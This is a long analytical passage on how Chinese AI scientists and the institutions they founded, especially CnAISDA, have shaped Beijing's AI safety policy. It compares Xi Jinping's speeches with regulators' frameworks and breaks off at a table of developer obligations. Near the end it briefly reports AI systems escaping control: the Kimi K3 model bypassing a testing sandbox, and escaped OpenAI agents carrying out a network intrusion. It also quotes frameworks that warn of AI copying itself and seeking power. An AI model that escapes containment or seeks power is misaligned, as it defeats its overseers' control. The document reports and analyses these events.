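Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been thinking about machines more intelligent than people since at least 2015, when he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a "superbrain". He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted it might turn out to be an angel or a devil. His forecast for when such machines will arrive has stayed close to 2045. In 2024 he said that within twenty years AI would do anything people can do, orders of magnitude faster, and asked what would be left for humans.

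His proposed remedies have changed more than his forecast. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In 2025 he said the right response to danger was to speed up defences, and that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He has also called for spending as much effort on the risks as on development, though he doubted that anyone would.

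The spear and shield comparison suits some dangers better than others. Better defences help against criminals who use AI to attack computer networks, and a government can build them without slowing AI development. But if developers lose control of their own AI, no one can reliably direct it, and defences would have to withstand something more intelligent than the people who built them. Huang's own institution has not followed his advice. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that the academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

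Zhou Bowen has put much more of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's effort into safety. Under his best-known proposal, the "AI-45° Law", every gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Taken literally, this would require a laboratory to hold back a model whenever safety fell behind. But capability and safety have no common unit, and changing the scale of either axis changes the slope of the line. The law works as a slogan against neglecting safety, but a regulator could not enforce it without first deciding how to measure both.

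Zhou's laboratory has also described three levels of safety methods. At the first level, training makes a model behave roughly as intended. At the second, people can intervene in the system and correct it. At the third, the model examines its own actions and keeps improving its understanding of human values. Some of this, such as understanding a model's internal mechanisms, is still a research goal, so the framework is more a list of problems to solve than a plan.

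More recently Zhou has said that developers should "make safe AI" from the start instead of trying to "make AI safe" after building it. His main example is the model SafeWork-R1. Its developers trained it on examples of reasoning, then rewarded it for answers a computer could check, which is close to how other companies train their reasoning models. The laboratory's tests of dangerous capabilities are a stronger contribution and among the best such work in China. They would also be more useful to a leader who wanted to know how near a dangerous system was, because they measure what models can do now.

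### AGI and war

No known article or speech by an academician treats an American lead in AGI as a military threat, proposes sabotaging a rival's AI project, or discusses going to war over one. Tan Tieniu's 2018 lecture covered competition in AI weapons, but not these subjects. A thorough search of Chinese military and policy journals might find a text that does, and academicians may have discussed these subjects in secret writing.

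Two professors at the People's Liberation Army's National Defense University, neither described as an academician, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, on 21 January 2025. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng, held the rank of major general and designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. The article avoids the usual ambiguity by using the English abbreviation "AGI", which an editor's note defines as intelligence on a par with that of humans.

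Rong and Hu argue that AGI will favour attack over defence, because autonomous weapons will be fast, numerous and hard to stop, so the best defence would be to strike first. Each side would know that the other had reached the same conclusion, and both would have more reason to attack in a crisis, even if neither wanted a war. Better intelligence might prevent some miscalculations, but it could also make commanders overconfident. They also ask whether people could control an AGI more capable than themselves, and insist that AI remain under human control. They end by urging readers to learn to work with AGI and to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary using it.

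The article is about fighting with AGI, but its reasoning could extend to preventing a rival from building it. If whoever has AGI gains by striking first, a country about to fall behind has a motive to act before its rival's system is ready. Rong and Hu do not make this argument. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in later military writing, which turned to practical matters such as buying and using DeepSeek's models.

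### How a leader might judge a rival's project

Many people in Chinese AI companies give another reason for calm, which is that China can follow where others lead. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent, told the January 2026 meeting that once anyone makes a discovery in AI, China can reproduce it very quickly and often does better in particular areas. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, says that Chinese laboratories also expect to benefit from American work on safety. For a follower, an American project is partly a free experiment, because it shows which methods work while the Americans pay for the failures.

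Following another country's lead would probably be safe for AI that matches people at most tasks, since a country that got it a year late would lose only a year of growth and some military advantage. It might not be safe for AI that improves itself, because the leader's system could pull further ahead each month while the follower was still copying the last version. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026), gives the impression that Chinese companies have come to expect AGI but not superintelligence. If China's leadership shares that expectation, it could believe that AGI is near without concluding that an American lead would be decisive.

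Even superintelligence might not be decisive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said, in Sheehan's paraphrase, that "it's all over" if the US loses the AI contest to China. Sheehan replies that specialists in nuclear security find it very hard to believe that such an AI could disable another country's nuclear weapons. China's leaders, who have a nuclear arsenal, have the same reason to doubt that an American superintelligence would leave China helpless.

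A leader who concluded that AGI was near and decisive would also have to face China's shortage of computing power. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January meeting that the United States had perhaps ten to a hundred times as much. He gave a Chinese company a 20 per cent chance of leading the world in three to five years, and called that very optimistic. Advice that AGI is decisive could therefore lead Beijing to start a crash programme that would probably fail to overtake the United States, or to seek an agreement that restrains both countries.

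Which of these options looks better depends largely on whether anyone could control AGI. If the first country to build it can control it, the other has reason to catch up or interfere. If nobody can control it, stealing or copying it would mean taking on the danger too, and China would have reason to slow its own project as well as to want the American one slowed.

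## The founding of China's AI safety association

In February 2025, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and several colleagues launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris with official consent. Scientists need that consent to represent China abroad, though they can warn about AI without the government's agreement. The association is the clearest case of Chinese scientists turning concern about frontier AI into an institution. It has since held meetings and released voluntary commitments for companies, but it has no known power over any Chinese developer.

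*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the founding. Published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, it draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. These sources probably capture the founders' side better than the government's, because people who built an institution are usually readier to talk about it than the officials who approved it. The founders also have reason to emphasise their own part. Singer and colleagues could not establish which agency approved the association or how that agency made its decision.

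Carnegie also has ties to the founders. Its experts took part in the launch event, and a month after the study appeared, Carnegie co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai with two Tsinghua institutes led by CnAISDA founders. Those ties probably helped the researchers get interviews, but they also make the study a somewhat friendly source.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. These government-backed bodies study the risks of advanced models, and the British and American ones also test the models. The British institute planned to check, for example, whether a model could help a novice launch a cyberattack. China sent a group of academics led by a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the summit's declaration, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's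 new AI safety institute?* (2025). According to Singer and colleagues, the founders' wish for a Chinese counterpart to these institutes began with the summit.

The first public sign came seven months later, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in June 2024. Max Tegmark, the American physicist who later joined Zeng Yi and Xue on the Washington panel, spoke in a discussion of AI safety, and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. Their response shows that the idea was already acceptable in public, but not that they were lobbying for it. In July the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some observers took as a sign that an institute was coming.

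Several groups then tried to become that institute. Zeng, who was among the first, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. At the United Nations in September, he showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The name on the slide is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA now uses. Zeng also became head of a new safety institute for the city of Beijing. Another group with a similar name had opened in Shanghai in July. DigiChina found a website from that autumn with the same Chinese name as CnAISDA but a different English name, and with no named people or organisations behind it.

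In October 2024, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the American policy institute IAPS, was still surveying the Chinese bodies that foreign institutes might deal with. Elmgren and Guest, two of the Carnegie study's three authors, wrote it.

In November the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. China was not one of the network's ten members, although some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting as individuals. DigiChina reports three explanations for China's absence that observers discussed in private. Chinese bureaucracy may have been too slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of creating an institute and then not being invited. If slow bureaucracy was the reason, competition among Chinese safety advocates may have helped keep China out.

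CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which Xue heads, organised the event. According to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), Xue told the audience that the association was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government had issued in October 2023. Xue thus presented the new safety body as a way to carry out a policy the leaders had already adopted, much as the four scientists of 1986 opened their letter to Deng with Premier Zhao's own phrase.

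### A coalition of eight institutions

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, whereas Britain created a new government organisation with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

| Member | What it is | Part in the association |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University in Beijing | Supplies the address and telephone number |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute headed by Yao | Helped to organise the launch |
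| Institute of Automation | Research institute of CAS | Employs Zeng |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | State-backed research centre | Hosted the June 2024 conference |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Builds and tests advanced models |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research institute of the industry ministry | Tests models and manages the company commitments |
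| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research institute of the industry ministry | Unclear |
| Peking University | University in Beijing | Took part in the launch |

CCID differs from the other members in that it had done little on AI policy. Its other work includes coordinating more than 20 organisations, among them the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, or that it might represent industrial development alongside members who care more about safety.

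Neither national academy appears to have joined as a whole. I-AIIG's report on the launch lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but CnAISDA's website and later descriptions list only the academy's Institute of Automation. The founders seem to have relied more on universities, ministry institutes and personal standing than on the academies' formal advisory channels.

Zeng's Beijing institute and the new Shanghai group are not members either, though the website lists Zeng himself as one of CnAISDA's leading figures. A network suited the government because it could support several competing groups without choosing among them, but it left nobody clearly in charge. At the launch, the website named ten experts but no director, and it existed only in English.

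The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", while its official English name reverses them. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. But it may be less deliberate, because I-AIIG's English report of the launch uses both orders.

### The founders

Singer and colleagues describe the founders as policy entrepreneurs, people outside formal power who promote an idea until the government takes it up. Yao brought scientific prestige and, through the IDAIS meetings, close contact with foreign scientists who feared losing control of AI. Xue brought access to the State Council and experience writing AI principles for the science ministry. He had also been the main drafter of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, a useful argument for a government that wants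 to be seen providing such goods. Zeng had promoted the network early and had contacts at the United Nations.

The association's most prominent spokesperson was Fu Ying, a former diplomat rather than a scientist. She was a vice-minister of foreign affairs, one of the highest-ranking women in the ministry's history, and now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The centre has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security, and in 2019 she led the drafting of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. Although CnAISDA's website does not mention her, she announced in Paris that it was China's equivalent of a safety institute, and repeated this in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. She probably knew better than any of the scientists how to describe such a body in terms the foreign ministry could accept.

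Her article also shows how the founders combined safety with China's interests. She urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risk despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source models, which many Chinese companies release, against Yoshua Bengio's warning that publishing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that open models might be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. The founders may not all agree on this, since the London statement that Yao signed in 2026 supported Bengio's position.

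### What the launch document promised

At the launch CnAISDA circulated a document with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese:

1. Build a global framework for AI safety, with the United Nations at the centre and safety institutes sharing their methods.
2. Cooperate against disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.
3. Agree on risks and red lines, and give early warning of systems that could cause catastrophe.
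4. Share information on safety standards and regulation.
5. Set up international research networks and expert panels to assess risks.
6. Help developing countries to govern AI and test its safety.

The third proposal is the most important for frontier risk. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". A threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which developers or governments must take notice. One might be the ability to give a beginner real help in making a dangerous virus. Red lines had already appeared in the statement that Yao, Xue and Zeng signed in Beijing in March 2024, so a document by a body that claimed to represent China now included ideas from a meeting of scientists.

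The Chinese version is weaker on this point. It calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention "thresholds", so a government could promise to give warnings without deciding in advance what would trigger one. The first proposal, however, is at least as strong in Chinese as in English. It would give the international community the means to curb the "distribution and operation" of dangerous models.

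In either language, the document commits CnAISDA's members to very little. It proposes no specific thresholds, does not specify who would set them, and attaches no consequence to crossing one. Most of its requests are addressed to governments and "the international community", and a Chinese company could support these requests without testing or delaying anything.

### Victory or permission

Singer and colleagues call the association "a significant victory" for people who had long warned about catastrophe. The best evidence for this is that CnAISDA's founders put existential risk into its first public document, when they could have confined the association to fake videos and privacy. By early 2025 many governments were no longer interested in the risk of losing control of AI. Neither France nor India mentioned it when announcing their own institutes that January, and at the Paris summit US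 Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Singer and colleagues also think that the government probably backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. China had missed the first meeting of the network of institutes, and three months later it had a body whose stated task was "representing the Chinese side" in talks with those institutes. The launch's location, the language of the website and the choice of a retired diplomat to explain the association were all aimed at foreigners. I-AIIG's summary of the speeches also supports this view. Only the two foreign speakers, Tegmark and the Canadian policy expert Duncan Cass-Beggs, discussed loss of control. The Chinese speakers talked more about applications, standards and the balance between innovation and regulation, and a law professor warned against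 using security as an excuse to sacrifice development.

Both explanations are probably right. The founders wanted a body that would address catastrophic risks, officials wanted to take part in meetings abroad, and one institution could serve both purposes. The Chinese government might well have created some counterpart to the foreign institutes even without Yao and Xue, once ten governments had one. Yao and Xue's influence is therefore clearer in the topics the association discusses than in its existence.

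In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, said publicly that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". This was the first such confirmation by an official, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the commission might be CnAISDA's sponsor. If it is, CnAISDA depends on an agency that is mainly concerned with economic growth and would be an awkward sponsor for any proposal to slow down a Chinese developer.

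The association's later work is one way to judge how much its founders won. A government worried about catastrophe would have reason to give it staff, money and the right to inspect Chinese models, none of which it would need if it existed only for diplomacy. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an update by the same three researchers later in 2025, also says that a larger domestic role would be stronger evidence of the leadership's concern. At that time CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website.

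### What it has done since the launch

CnAISDA's first big event after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in July 2025. It was the conference's first main session devoted explicitly to AI safety. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, who had not yet given his Politburo lecture, warned at the session that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Also at the conference, Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo on AI that April, said that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop in ways humans could not predict or control. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public statement by him on frontier safety. The speech makes it more likely that he mentioned loss of control to the Politburo than his older writings alone would suggest, but his views could have changed in the three months after the lecture.

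The session's most concrete result was a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had made in December 2024. Their promises included safety teams, testing and more openness about their models. The revision added a promise to take part in international discussions and broadened the one on frontier risks, without defining those risks. Five more companies signed, according to Concordia AI. But AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round, so the organisers may have counted the original signatories without asking them to sign again. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies' published descriptions of how they carry them out are fairly generic.

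In March 2026 experts from CnAISDA joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, which helps run IDAIS. The visitors presented research on international agreements about extreme AI risks and on ways to verify that countries were keeping them, according to I-AIIG (2026). On 18 July, during the World AI Conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening discussion on testing and standards for more than 70 people. They included conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, as well as officials from foreign embassies.

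I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that Yao presented new methods for testing models automatically and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a scale for rating developers' safety practices. The work came from Tsinghua and the laboratory, not from any association staff. The participants also discussed what role safety institutes should have, which was evidently still an open question 17 months after the launch.

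CnAISDA does not appear to have published any test of a model, and no recommendation from it to the Chinese government is publicly known, though it could have sent advice in internal reports that were not made public. Its members do test models. CAICT runs its own safety assessments and invited companies to register for the first round of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as biological misuse, deception and models that copy themselves. They also tested 18 leading models against it. This work is the closest any member has come to the warning thresholds in the launch document, but it was the laboratory's own project.

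Some of CnAISDA's leading figures have gained influence at home through other bodies. In 2026 Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, became chair of a group that writes national AI safety standards, and Wei Kai of CAICT became one of its vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The other vice-chairs come from police and cybersecurity institutions, which may have different priorities. Standards can affect every Chinese developer, so this group could matter more for frontier risk than CnAISDA.

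Observers disagree about whether the lack of a central institute matters. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute. He sees a growing division of labour, in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for. In the same collection, Alvin Graylin is less hopeful. People close to China's regulators told him that officials still understood safety mainly as controlling information, and that most laboratories treated it as complying with rules.

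Even Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to another company's model before release. The laboratory also develops models, so it would be judging its competitors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, from mid-2026, concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". It finds a similar problem in Washington, where the agency that knows most about testing models cannot block their release.

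Nothing suggests that this changed for CnAISDA in the autumn. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter up to the end of October 2026 cover a new national safety framework, export controls on models and a regulator's warning about loss of control, but not the association. A quiet change might not have made the headlines, but a new power to inspect Chinese models almost certainly would have.

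### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's leaders have put much more public effort into another body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, at the conference where CnAISDA held its safety session, and Xi repeated the proposal that autumn. Twenty-nine countries founded WAICO on 16 July 2026 as an organisation outside the United Nations system, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia were among the founders, and no major Western democracy joined. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony.

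WAICO is an organisation of governments and has no publicly known formal link to CnAISDA, a coalition of research institutions that deals with foreign safety institutes. WAICO mainly aims to spread AI to developing countries. The day after the signing, Xi promised those countries 5,000 training places over five years. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Fu Ying's centre, CISS, likewise presents WAICO as a stronger voice for the Global South.

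In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Graylin agrees with her about China's intentions, but finds that WAICO's programme closely matches what the UN wants to offer poorer countries. The two views are compatible, since training people on Chinese models would both help them and create customers.

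WAICO took up the part of CnAISDA's launch document that best suited Chinese diplomacy, help for developing countries. Its three announced goals were cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and coordinated governance, with no mention of red lines or warnings of catastrophe. WAICO went from a premier's proposal to an agreement signed by 29 governments in less than a year, while the older CnAISDA still had no known authority over any Chinese model.

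## How far leaders' words and rules follow the scientists

If CnAISDA's founders have changed policy, leaders' statements and regulators' rules should show it. The statements have changed a good deal. In 2018 Xi Jinping wanted AI to be "controllable", and by July 2026 he was calling for measures to "forestall loss of control". Andrew Yao and Xue Lan had put their names to warnings of that danger more than two years earlier. The rules for companies that build advanced models have changed much less, and Xi's new language could also be explained in several ways that don't involve scientists.

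### Six statements compared

The shares in the last column are rough word counts of the English versions, by different translators.

| Date and occasion | On development | On risk | Share on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018, Politburo session on AI | Gain the initiative in global competition; hold core technologies "in our own hands" | Prevent "potential risks"; keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable" | 7% |
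| July 2024, Central Committee decision | A general programme of reform | "Institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety" | One phrase |
| 25 April 2025, Politburo session on AI | "Win superiority" through basic research, chips and software | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | 13% |
| 30 January 2026, Politburo session on future industries | Seize the commanding heights of science and industry | Technology running out of control, ethical failures, misuse of data | One sentence |
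| 8 July 2026, speech to the academies | "High-level self-reliance" | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response for all of science | 8% |
| 17 July 2026, World AI Conference | Open source, shared growth, help for developing countries | "Inherent and secondary risks"; "forestall loss of control" | 12% |

Xi Jinping's 2018 remarks on AI put competition ahead of risk. He called the rapid development of AI an "important strategic handhold" for China, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), and urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" beyond existing research. Two sentences near the end addressed risk, in a passage about public services, policing and daily life. They covered law, ethics and national security, but not what might go wrong with the technology itself.

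In a July 2024 decision, the Central Committee committed the Party to supervising AI safety, but the wording does not specify which risks will be supervised or who will supervise them. An anonymous ChinaTalk contributor wrote in spring 2025 that the promise had "yet to bear any substantive fruit" apart from the founding of CnAISDA.

The April 2025 readout has a separate paragraph on risk. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of expert comments, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI point out that Chinese leaders had never called AI's risks "unprecedented" before, and that documents at this level usually give safety a sentence or two. But the paragraph is about 75 words long in English, almost the same length as the two sentences from 2018. Its share of the text is nearly double theirs because Xinhua's summary of everything else was shorter. The paragraphs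 on research, chips, industry, data and policy support are together about four times as long as the one on risk.

Xi uses the word "controllable" for both concerns. In the paragraph on chips, as CSET translates it, he wants an "autonomously controllable" system of hardware and software, meaning one that does not depend on foreign suppliers. In the paragraph on risk, he wants AI itself to be controllable. Counting how often leaders use the word would therefore mix up the two concerns.

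The experts in the DigiChina collection disagreed about how much the April readout had changed. Scott Singer, who later co-wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, called it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". Helen Toner of CSET was more struck by how little was new. The readout did not mention large language models, agents or AGI. Paul Triolo thought the paragraph on chips responded to what the leaders probably saw as the existential threat of falling behind. Singer is right about the tone, but Toner's observation matters more for judging the scientists' influence, because Yao and his colleagues had been warning about particular abilities of particular kinds of system.

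### The speech behind the January readout

The January 2026 session shows how much a readout can leave out. Xinhua's official English summary stressed "gaining a competitive edge" and seizing the initiative. The Chinese version in China Information News (2026) refers more bluntly to seizing the "commanding heights" of science and industry. Neither phrase would lead a reader to expect a warning about loss of control.

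The warning is in the speech itself, which the Party journal Qiushi later printed as Xi's *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026). It comes in the last of five groups of measures, after measures that include tax and financial support, a leading role for state-owned companies, and tolerance of failure. In the Chinese text, Xi asks officials to build systems for monitoring technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies, to deal in advance with new dangers such as technology running out of control, breaches of ethics and misuse of data. He wants the state both to give the new industries room and to manage them well.

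The comparison is less certain because only summaries of Xi's remarks in 2018 and April 2025 are public, whereas two of the 2026 texts are complete. He may have mentioned loss of control at the earlier sessions too. If he did, his views have changed less than they appear to in the table.

### Two speeches in July 2026

Xi's speech to the members of both academies on 8 July 2026 is good evidence of what he wants from them. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), he called for self-reliance, better use of research money and faster conversion of discoveries into products. AI appears only once in that summary, in a list of fields for major projects. Near the end, the summary briefly mentions that he also asked for ethical standards and for better monitoring, warning and emergency response.

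The English summary also left out Xi's description of AI as an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) quotes the phrase and takes it as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". A vice-minister of science had already called AI a double-edged sword in 2017, but "increasingly apparent" is new and implies that Xi had seen evidence.

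Nine days later Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The official text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), makes risk the second of its four themes. He asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, prevent malicious use, and ensure that AI is "always under human control". Near the end he called for efforts to forestall loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI.

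Xi's wording on risk was sharper than in April 2025, but risk took up about the same share of the speech. He did not mention self-reliance, probably because the audience included foreign governments that China hoped to attract to its new organisation, WAICO. In the middle of the passage on risk, he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, evidently a complaint about American restrictions.

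It is also unclear whether Xi means the same thing by "loss of control" as Yao and Zeng Yi do. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's leading theoretical journal defined human control broadly enough to include preserving people's own judgement and power. Arcesati thinks "inherent" risks might refer to flaws in the design of models, which would bring Xi's meaning closer to the scientists', but she finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of foreign safety researchers.

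### Where the early-warning formula came from

Xi's April 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is the usual example of scientists' influence. Two months earlier, CnAISDA had asked in its launch document for early warning of AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. ChinaTalk's contributor found Xi's language closer to that document than to earlier policy statements, and concluded that the thinking of Yao and Xue was "finding resonance at the very top of the Party hierarchy". Singer also took the readout of Xi's remarks as a sign that CnAISDA was gaining influence.

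However, the three steps are routine in Chinese administration. Chapter 5 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, is titled "Monitoring, Early Warning and Emergency Response". The 2021 Data Security Law requires similar mechanisms for data, and the 2007 Emergency Response Law requires them for disasters. The 2017 AI plan also called for early warning. Wagner and Zhou, in the DigiChina collection, consider Xi's exact phrase new but find similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan.

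Xue's committee wrote one of those precedents, the 2021 norms, so he may have helped to attach the formula to AI long before CnAISDA existed. But he, like any official, could have taken the formula from the law.

Xi's later speeches make it seem even less likely that he took the formula from AI scientists. In January 2026 he applied it to all future industries, on 8 July to science and technology in general, and on 17 July to AI again. A speechwriter could have inserted it each time without knowing that CnAISDA existed. The unusual parts of the association's document, the thresholds fixed in advance and the reference to existential risk, do not appear in any of Xi's known statements.

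### A phrase that changed its meaning

In April 2025 Xi called AI a potential "international public good", a more distinctive phrase and so a better test of whether leaders' words follow the scientists'. In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. Xue had led a report that described AI safety in these terms, as had the Venice statement he signed in September 2024. Singer thinks Xi's wording came "directly" from such statements.

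ChinaTalk's contributor finds this plausible but points out two differences. Xue applied the phrase to safety, because a country that prevents a disaster protects its neighbours too. Xi applied it to AI itself, in a passage about helping poorer countries build their own capabilities. Xi also used the Chinese word for "international" rather than the one for "global", a distinction missing from Xinhua's English report. The contributor's cynical reading is that China was offering a good deal to countries that work with it on AI.

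If Xi did take the phrase from Xue, he used it to promote Chinese technology abroad and left out the argument about preventing disasters. A leader's use of a scientist's words therefore does not show that the scientist persuaded anyone about risk.

### The strongest match is in a regulator's document

The official text that most resembles the scientists' warnings is the AI safety framework of September 2024, issued under the guidance of the internet regulator. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), it was the first such Chinese framework to explicitly include a scenario in which humans lose control of AI in the future. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that AI will obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and then compete with humans for control.

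Six months earlier, Yao, Xue and others had signed red lines in Beijing that also covered self-copying and power-seeking. The organisers say the red lines were presented to senior officials. Both texts name these two specific abilities, the red lines came first, and a meeting is known to have taken place in between. This is better evidence of influence than anything in Xi's speeches, but it is not proof, because foreign researchers had written about both abilities for years and the regulator's staff could read their work. The framework also includes self-awareness, which the red lines did not cover.

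The second version, from September 2025, went further and described a sudden "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. This leap is close to the "intelligence explosion" in the 2021 paper that carried Gao Wen's name. The new version also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to a later expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

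Xi's vocabulary of July 2026 probably came from the second framework, which classifies some risks as inherent in the technology and others as derived from its use. Xi's "inherent and secondary" translate the same Chinese terms. Scientists may therefore have influenced him indirectly, by persuading the people who write standards, whose terms then reached his speechwriters. That would fit the long delay, about 22 months, between the first framework's mention of loss of control and Xi's mention of it in a speech on AI.

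### Other reasons for the change

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that while Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulated applications instead. Chinese models are now approaching the frontier, so China faces the problem too. The company Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model at the time of the Shanghai conference. AsiaOne reports that in August the model bypassed a sandbox, a closed testing environment meant to contain it, at Britain's AI Security Institute.

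This explains the timing of Xi's speech better than the scientists' warnings do, because those warnings had changed little since 2023. It is a less convincing explanation for the September 2024 framework, which came out before DeepSeek's success, when Chinese developers were further behind.

Lu also gives a diplomatic reason. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had signed an appeal for international red lines, and China benefits from appearing to share their concerns because it wants to sell and govern AI abroad. Xi's two speeches of July 2026 support Lu, since he put self-reliance first when addressing Chinese scientists and discussed control at greater length with foreigners. The January speech fits less well, because Xi gave it to the Politburo behind closed doors and the version in Qiushi was for Party officials. The comparison of AI to a double-edged sword was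 also meant for a domestic audience.

Officials were also alarmed by American models. In an article of 13 September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a possible danger to China's most important computer networks, according to AsiaOne. The article appeared too late to explain Xi's July speech, although the ministry may have given the same warning internally much earlier. Chen was worried about a capable foreign model attacking Chinese networks, whereas the scientists mainly fear a model that its own developers cannot stop. A leader who accepted Chen's warning would want stronger defences and probably stronger Chinese models, which Gao Wen has also recommended.

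The two fears overlapped in that summer's incidents. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said it had used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents. After that, Chinese officials could see from the incident itself, without scientists' advice, that loss of control was possible.

The scientists could have had influence under any of these explanations. Leaders alarmed by an event still need someone to interpret it and suggest what to do, as China's biologists probably did after the birth of the gene-edited twins. Judging by the dates, I think that events and better AI models explain when Xi spoke, and that many of his words came from the regulators. The scientists probably contributed most clearly to how the regulators described the danger.

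### What developers have to do

Words cost a government little, so rules are a harder test. The scientists' requests can be set beside what Beijing had adopted by early December 2026:

| Scientists' request | Official position | Known binding duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
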